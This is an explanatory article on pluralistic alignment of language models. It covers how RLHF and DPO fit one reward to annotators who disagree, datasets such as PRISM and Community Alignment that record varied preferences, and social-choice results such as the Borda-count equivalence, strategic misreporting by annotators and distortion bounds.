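# Pluralistic alignment of language models and the limits of predefined categories and demographic data

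## Training a language model on human judgements

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer requests in ways people find useful. Much of this further training uses human judgements. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and they often disagree. Alignment means getting a system to act in line with human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment is the set of proposals for making language models accommodate or represent such disagreement.

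A language model is hard to use before the further training called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how the large model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Lambert divides post-training into three parts. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning adjusts style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. A newer stage uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks whose answers a program can check. Disagreement between people matters most in preference fine-tuning, where the established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

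### One prompt, from two answers to an updated model

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", from a public dataset that pairs the prompt with two answers. The first is a 356-word answer that works through a numbered list of factors, and the second is a 53-word answer that leaves the choice to personal preference.

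*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. A model that has already learned from human-written demonstrations generates candidate answers to a prompt. An annotator, meaning a person whose judgements of model answers developers use for training or testing, chooses between them. The record of that choice is called a preference comparison. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time, since a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

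The comparisons then go into a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer the short necklace answer, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is ln 4, or about 1.39. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 1.39 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 101.39 and 100.

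Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. When the gap between the two scores is 1.39, the penalty is 0.22 for each of the 80 majority choices and 1.61 for each of the 20 minority choices, and any other gap would make the total penalty higher.

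In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. Without this penalty, the model could begin to produce answers unlike any that the annotators saw, for which the scores mean little, or repeat a handful of high-scoring ones.

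*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this problem, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). The result therefore depends heavily on β. If the starting model was equally likely to give either necklace answer and β is 1, the updated model favours the short one by 4 to 1, just as the annotators did. If β is 0.1, the odds become 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the model almost never gives the answer that one annotator in five wanted. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but they move the model towards it.

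Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the solution to express an answer's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the language model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for both answers. That term cancels when developers put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, so they can fit the language model directly to the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

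Training on comparisons works well enough to explain why it has spread. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Where the method assumes one standard

The reward r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the person judging. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that every comparison comes from a single hidden reward function, with some randomness in the choices. An 80% preference for the short necklace answer could therefore arise in two ways. All 100 annotators might lean mildly towards it, each picking it four times in five, or 80 might always want brevity and 20 always want detail. The reward gap is 1.39 in both cases. In the second case, a model that knew which kind of reader it had could satisfy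 everyone, but the fitted scores don't distinguish the two groups. DPO uses the same formula and so also assumes a single reward function.

Replacing the annotators does not remove the shared standard either. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model judges by them, so the list becomes the standard. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone could write a list that captures plural human values.

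Researchers knew early on that annotators disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between people who understand the task in the same way and are trying to be consistent, especially when the candidate answers are similar. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators comparing two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time.

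Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model reflects the preferences of particular contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data could not show where a second would have disagreed. They considered it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

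The InstructGPT paper also gives evidence that annotators share much of the standard. A fresh group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. When the researchers split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. But the fresh annotators came from the same vendors, and people are unlikely to disagree when one model is much better than the other.

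### Four reasons why annotators disagree

To study disagreement between annotators, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind the datasets MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of 10,000 comparisons, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of 12,000. Leaving aside cases where nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref comparisons and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then examined samples by hand and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, often finding several causes in one example. To decide what a model should do, it is enough to distinguish four broader sources of disagreement: error, taste, differing values and differing circumstances.

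Some disagreements between annotators come from error. For example, if one answer correctly says that 2028 is a leap year and another confidently explains why it isn't, a hurried annotator may pick the second. Such disagreements aren't worth preserving. Mistakes in the answers that some annotators missed or gave little weight contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also cites a finding that people judge inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

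Disagreement over the necklace prompt is a matter of taste. Some readers like a full list, others want two sentences, and neither group is wrong. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. A model should preserve such differences, and doing so has little downside, because giving one reader a short answer doesn't prevent another from getting a long one.

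Disagreements about values are harder to handle. One prompt in MultiPref is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The first answer rejects the idea and the second offers methods, so an annotator's choice depends partly on what they think people owe to animals. A model that always gives the majority's answer favors one side of a moral dispute, often without the user noticing. This kind of disagreement is also worth preserving, within limits. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) confines it to "reasonable" answers, those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or with substantial public support, and lets developers add safety restrictions.

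Differences in readers' circumstances can look like differences in taste, but they are matters of fact. An explanation of "Schrödinger's cat" that brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics suits a physics student but loses a newcomer who has only overheard the phrase. Both might well agree on which answer suits whom. A model should match its answer to the reader's situation, and it can often do so by asking a question. Asking also helps with many vague prompts, where annotators disagree because each has guessed a different task. Vagueness contributed to about a fifth of the sampled disagreements in each dataset.

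These percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately. Their Cohen's κ values were 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The broad finding that carelessness explains only a minority of the splits is more reliable than any single percentage.

The sources of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice, because a single preference comparison looks the same whichever source produced it. Repetition helps. Xu and Jurgens distinguish random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn because it recurs. But a systematic pattern can still be a mistake. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception held by half of all people, which nobody wants a model to assert in half of its answers. Whether to preserve a disagreement therefore depends on the question as well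 as the people, and above all on whether evidence can settle the question.

### Serving many people and fitting one

Personalisation means fitting a model's answers to one user, while pluralistic alignment means serving or representing many people who differ. Ziems and colleagues count personalisation as a special case of pluralistic alignment, since a model that can adapt to any user serves a varied public. The two goals differ when everybody has to read the same text, such as a summary of a disputed policy on a public website, or when a user would gain from meeting a view they do not hold. Ziems and colleagues warn that personalised models may create echo chambers. Success in personalisation is measured by one user's judgement, and success in pluralistic alignment by the judgements of a reference population, which someone has to choose.

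For either goal, a developer has to decide how to describe the people concerned. A developer can use a predefined category, which is a social group or value dimension chosen before anyone examines the preference data. For the necklace prompt, the system might use the fact that the user is a 34-year-old woman to predict what she would like. It might instead use her past choices, such as her picking the shorter answer in nine of the last ten comparisons. With no information about her, it could either mention both options or use an estimate of how opinion divides among people in general.

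*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists methods that adapt to the preferences of groups, learn a reward model for each person, or question individuals to find out what they want. Categories are easy to collect, but they help only to the extent that members of a category resemble one another, and Xu and Jurgens caution that group identity does not uniformly predict how an individual will judge. A record of a person's past choices is more informative, but new users have none. Collecting no information about users requires nothing of them, but the system then cannot tell which of two good answers a particular user would prefer.

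### How the research programme got its name

The ideas behind pluralistic alignment are older than the name. Xu and Jurgens trace doubts that every item has a single correct label to work by Aroyo and Welty in 2015. In 2023, Cabitza and colleagues set out "perspectivism", the view that language technology should preserve annotators' different viewpoints. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that developers might train models to adopt the preferences of particular groups.

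"Pluralistic alignment" became the name of a research programme in February 2024, with the *Roadmap* by Sorensen and colleagues. In his doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) claims to have coined the term but credits earlier work on the problem. The programme emerged then because language models had become general tools for a large and varied public, while their training still aimed at an average preference and treated variation around it as noise. Early tests also suggested that alignment training moved models' answers to survey questions further from those of real populations. The *Roadmap* added a political objection to these technical ones, that many societies regard the acceptance of competing values as a good in itself.

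Researchers have built datasets, training methods and tests around three proposed aims for a pluralistic model: presenting the range of reasonable answers, answering faithfully from a chosen perspective, or reproducing the spread of opinion in a population. The first PANDORA workshop, on pluralistic approaches to language technology, took place in Budapest in October 2026. The opening paper in its proceedings, which the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites, is *Demographic pluralism*.

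## How preference data records or loses disagreement

A model can learn to serve people who disagree only if its training data contain the disagreement. Developers usually look for it in a preference dataset, a large collection of preference comparisons, but annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious annotator still picks one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest, and the dataset doesn't record that she wanted a religious reply. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They note that survey researchers have studied for decades how the options offered affect the opinions a survey finds, while builders of preference datasets have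 mostly let language models generate the options.

### What a single choice leaves out

Picking one winner also hides other answers that people would have accepted. For example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark answers as acceptable or not. Three of them judged the same three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that a majority accepted.

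However, the participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The result is good evidence that a forced choice hides acceptable alternatives, but weak evidence that those alternatives come from different cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural differences, since some appeal to local customs or practical circumstances.

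Some recorded choices express no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from cases where the annotator has no view, makes one up on the spot from whatever stands out, or responds to a flaw in the task. Rewording a question helps to expose made-up views, because they tend to change with the wording. A pluralistic method that preserved these views would treat noise as disagreement.

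### PRISM: a wider range of people

One way to capture more disagreement is to ask more varied people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. The group included samples built to match the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants filled in a survey about their background, values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They then held up to six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial.

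Participants received up to four answers to each opening message, from a pool of 21 models. They rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the rater's survey, so researchers can study one person's ratings or compare groups. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. The slider also records the strength of a preference. Scores of 90 and 85 indicate a much weaker preference than scores of 90 and 10, but a simple choice between the two answers would record the same result in both cases. However, people may use the scale differently, so one person's 70 may be equivalent to another's 50.

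Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings depended on who rated the models and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Ratings still differed within clusters of identical prompts. In one such cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

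The researchers then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the American sample as a whole better than representative panels' choices did, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than a majority.

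PRISM also contains preferences in people's own words, since the survey asked participants to write instructions for an AI system. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read all 1,500 replies and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while no other value reached 25%. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should seem human and how strict its safety restrictions should be. Many separated what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two finished answers cannot express. The replies averaged only 40 words, and two people coding the same sample agreed only moderately (a Cohen's κ of 0.49), so the percentages are approximate.

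PRISM does not directly measure how many people would disagree about a set of answers, because participants wrote their own prompts and each set normally has a single rater. The range of answers is also limited because they came from ordinary models, which are much less varied than the people judging them.

### Community Alignment: comparing people with models

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this gap in a study of 15,000 people and 21 models. To compare them, the researchers needed a scale, and they took one from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Inglehart and Welzel had analysed the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, with a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many related answers. They found two:

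- Traditional versus secular-rational values. The traditional end stresses religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority. The secular-rational end stresses reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
- Survival versus self-expression values. The survival end stresses economic and physical security and goes with low trust in outsiders. The self-expression end stresses autonomy, tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

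These dimensions are themselves predefined categories. The researchers chose them after a smaller study of about 200 people per country, in which participants could also write their own ideal answers. But the dimensions combine several attitudes, so someone who worries about money and welcomes foreigners has no clear place on the second dimension.

For the main study, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and showed each person 20. Every prompt came with four answers. Two were at opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. About 70% of the sets varied along the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and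 the rest along views of gender roles or individualism. A person's score was the average of their choices, with 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle but spread widely in every direction.

The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. An automated judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one that people had seen. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner combining secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, in which many separately built models produce the same kind of output. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but varied more. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

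The study's headline figure is that the English answers matched only 41% of human preferences. To get it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people whose own scores were at least as high on both. The figure therefore describes where people's values fall on the scale, not the share of answers they liked. It also excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, against 25% expected by chance. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that end of the scale two of the four answers. With the default included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial share in every country still favoured survival values. A dataset made only of answers in the usual style therefore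 misses preferences that many people hold, even though that style is popular.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers normally produce candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt and letting chance vary the results. Averaged across the models, only 15% of four-answer sets made this way contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is, did not reliably help, because answers can differ in wording and still express the same values.

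More runs are a poor remedy. If each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including one. Raising that chance to 60% would take about 23 answers, far more than an annotator can sensibly compare.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling instead, in which one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. Their version only requires changing the model's instructions. A single model receives the user's prompt and an instruction to write four answers that "represent diverse values", with a marker before each. It writes all four in one output, so the earlier answers are part of its input when it generates the later ones. Software splits the output at the markers and shows four separate answers to the annotator, who chooses as usual.

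The effect appears even in small talk. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the negatively correlated set, one answer suggested spending five minutes on the avoided task and another defended slowing down for a conversation. Although the instruction mentioned neither dimension, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% across the study's prompts. The share with a survival answer rose from 30% to only 53%.

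The researchers next tested whether the change affected what a model could learn. They paired PRISM's opening prompts with three kinds of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one Llama model. Instead of human annotators, an automated judge always chose the answer closest to a given value, as if everyone wanted traditional answers, for example.

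Four methods then learned from these choices. Prompt steering puts ten chosen answers into the model's instructions as examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. The third method was DPO, and the fourth was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. Finally, the judge compared each adapted model with the original. A win rate of 50% means that the model had not moved towards the target value. These are the win rates for traditional values with the larger of the two Llama models tested:

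| Method | Independent answers, 1 model | PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, 1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Drawing on 21 models helped little, because the models tend to agree. Across four values, four methods and two model sizes, negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, which stayed below 50%. The ordinary datasets were still of some use, since models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers won 60% to 65% of comparisons on survival values.

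The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. It agreed with human labels on 86% of test comparisons for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Because training and testing used the same standard, the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the large differences between the columns. But the experiment shows only that a model can learn what GPT-4o counts as traditional, and real people with traditional values might find the result a caricature. The researchers consider their negative finding about ordinary datasets stronger than their positive one, because they tested the new method on only two dimensions.

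### The released dataset

The Community Alignment dataset, which the same team built with negatively correlated sampling, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three answers were negatively correlated and one was a default answer. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. The team instructed annotators to follow their own opinion, and they explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

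The dataset provides the shared prompts that PRISM lacks, with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. It also has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it more useful for personalisation.

The annotators were a different group from the 15,000 survey participants and were less representative. They worked through a data-labelling company and needed some English even to judge answers in Hindi or Italian. Half of the French annotators had at least some graduate education, 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and people over 55 had trouble with the software. The team therefore also released subsets, totalling 2,215 people, that roughly match each country's generative AI users in age, gender and ethnicity. Where data on users' ethnicity were lacking, the team used national figures. The subsets do not correct for education or political views.

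The choice of topics is another limit. The team had a model write the shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, human rights and mental health, among other subjects. Annotators could raise these in their own messages, but the shared prompts, which many people judged, leave out much of what people disagree about most strongly.

### Opinion surveys as a substitute

Opinion polls cover politics, religion and abortion, and often have thousands of respondents. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They asked nine models each question and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They scored how close these probabilities were to people's answers, from 0 to 1, with larger penalties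 for more distant options. If everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even where people were divided. It matched liberals (0.72) better than very conservative people (0.66), but the older base model davinci, which had no such training, matched both groups better, at 0.77. The later model's low score therefore came partly from a political lean and partly from less varied answers, which made it less like everyone.

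GlobalOpinionQA extends the approach to other countries, with 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used it to test one Anthropic model. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave a probability of about 1% to the economy, which 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to Russian opinion.

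Both datasets are used to test whether a model's answers resemble a population's, but answering a survey is different from choosing between chatbot replies. A person who thinks sex before marriage is wrong may still want a chatbot to describe several views of it. The Community Alignment study offers some evidence that this difference matters. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not explain how countries differed in their choices among chatbot answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political, so the two kinds of data might agree better on contested topics. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it writes in conversation, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge.

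### Too few people in each group

PRISM, Community Alignment and OpinionQA all record demographic attributes, but often include too few people to show what a specific group, such as older Black women, prefers. The balanced American subset of Community Alignment has 350 annotators, of whom about 34 are Black, so ten judges drawn from it would include about one Black judge on average. The balanced French subset includes about 39 people aged 55 or over. Even if all 39 judged the same pair of answers and split evenly, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 16 percentage points. Combining attributes, such as age and race, leaves even fewer people in each group.

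Broader groups give steadier estimates but can hide errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates this with two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer an answer and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages still predicts the overall share, 50%, correctly. GlobalOpinionQA reports only national averages, so it cannot be used to detect such a mistake within a country.

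## What a single reward does when people disagree

Even when a dataset records disagreement well, ordinary training fits a single score to each answer. That score combines the judgements of people who want different things, so training applies some rule for combining them, whether or not the developers chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to a mixed population amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count.

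### Hidden context

Hidden context is their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool comparisons anonymously. Other examples are the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and different instructions, as when some annotators judge how helpful an answer is and others judge how harmless it is.

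Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company that runs it asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

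Utility here is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much an answer benefits a person. Answer A leaves out the grant, and answer B explains it.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of students | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% of students | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.60 |

If every student picks the answer they prefer, A wins 80% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores A 1.39 higher than B, the same gap as for the short necklace answer, even though B has the higher average utility. Each comparison records which answer suits a student better, but not how much better.

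A second example from the same paper shows that more comparisons would not solve the problem. Everyone gives answer A a utility of 0. In one population, half the people give answer B a utility of 3 and the other half give it −1. In another, half give B a utility of 1 and the other half give it −3. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their comparison data are identical. But B's average utility is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, so a method that learns only from these choices must be wrong about one of the populations.

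Training does rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution. Ordinary random variation in taste may come close to meeting these conditions. The student example does not, because the students who lose most from A gain most from B.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

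The Borda count ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model's fitted scores put answers in the same order if annotators judge randomly chosen pairs, comparisons are unlimited, and the model can give any answer any score.

The proof rests on a property of the Bradley–Terry formula. Training stops when no change to any score would make the recorded choices more probable, which happens when every answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

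Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

Both sums run over all the other answers c, σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a score gap, and p(a, c) is the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins. Suppose A wins more often than B overall but does not have a higher score. Then A's predicted win rate is no higher than B's against any third answer, and at most one half against B. A's predicted total is therefore no higher than B's. This contradicts A's larger number of actual wins, so A must have the higher score.

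With two answers, this is simply majority rule. With three, the result can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats B and C head to head, but B has the highest average. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the developers remove C, only the 60–40 comparison between A and B remains, and A gets the higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern with five people and three colours, in which three of the five prefer blue to red but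 red still wins.

Choosing B is not obviously unfair, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. The Borda count also never places an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favour broadly acceptable answers is one reason models can feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training.

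The influence of C is harder to defend. C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone likes less than B, yet including it determines whether A or B ranks higher. When one model generates all the candidates, the outcome of a disagreement between users may therefore depend on which variants the model happened to produce.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people prefer an answer. It equals the answer's average percentile across everyone's rankings of all the candidates, so an answer that one person urgently needs and one that another person slightly favours can both earn the top percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a case in which a majority prefers A to B and A has the higher average utility (6 versus 2.8), but training still gives B the higher score.

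They also checked the theorem in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, an option was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, so average utility kept rising. The fitted scores followed the Borda count, which falls sharply at 0.8.

Real reward models only roughly meet the theorem's conditions. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses that the result requires unrestricted reward functions, whereas a network shares its parameters across all prompts and usually learns from few comparisons on each. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is one person's choice, which may differ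 from what most people would have chosen.

### Incentives to misreport preferences

Voting theorists have long known that people can sometimes gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the three-answer example, B wins even though 60% of people favour A. If everyone in that 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop from 70% to 40% and A would win with 60%. A would still win if only just over a third of them did this.

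The other 40% can misreport their preferences too. They prefer C to A, so once A is about to win, they gain by claiming to prefer C to B. C then beats B in every comparison and A in 40% of them, so it wins with an average of 70%. Each group has reacted sensibly to the other, but the model learns to give C, which everyone considers worse than B.

This kind of manipulation requires at least three candidate answers, some knowledge of what other people will choose and enough people acting together. Contractors paid to judge random pairs have little reason to attempt it, but an organised group rating a public chatbot's answers would have more reason and more opportunity.

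Some methods reduce the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions the Median-of-MLEs, a learner by Kleine Buening and colleagues that leaves annotators little to gain from manipulating their labels. The paper's main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's ranking counts only if that person is picked. In the three-answer example, this rule would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%.

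### Distortion: how much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method delivers, and call the largest such ratio over all possible populations the method's distortion. When training picks A in the student example, it delivers 0.48 where 0.60 was possible, a ratio of 1.25. A method with a distortion of 1 would always deliver the best achievable average utility.

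Their model allows people to be inconsistent. Each person has their own utilities u and picks answer x over answer y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably choices follow preferences and is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty strength in RLHF. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.1, they pick the answer they prefer 62% of the time.

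This inconsistency is useful because it shows that a preference is weak. At β = 5, the richer students pick A only 62% of the time, while the poorer students almost always pick B. A's overall win rate falls from 80% to 49.9%, which puts B very slightly ahead. The failure in the student example therefore depends on people choosing consistently.

However, choices understate strong preferences. A utility gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from one half. Many mild preferences can therefore outweigh a few strong ones that matter more in total. Gölz and colleagues used this to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

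(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, the bound is about 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility. For large β, the bound grows in proportion to β, because more consistent choices reveal less about the strength of preferences.

Their proof uses a population much like the students. Suppose about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With the right group sizes, at β = 5, either answer is equally likely to win any comparison, so the data don't show which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20 and every other answer about 0.08, a ratio of 2.48. Lowering the 0.1 towards zero and adjusting the group sizes to match raises the ratio to 2.53.

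The bound applies for any number of people when each supplies one comparison and there are many candidate answers. If each person supplies two or more, a method could in principle use the links between one person's choices to identify the special answer. Even then, the bound holds for any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. Both RLHF and Nash learning, an alternative described below, do this.

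### What RLHF can lose

If nothing keeps the model near its starting point, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable bound, or about 6.42 at β = 5. The distortion is always above that bound, and for large β it is at least about twice as high.

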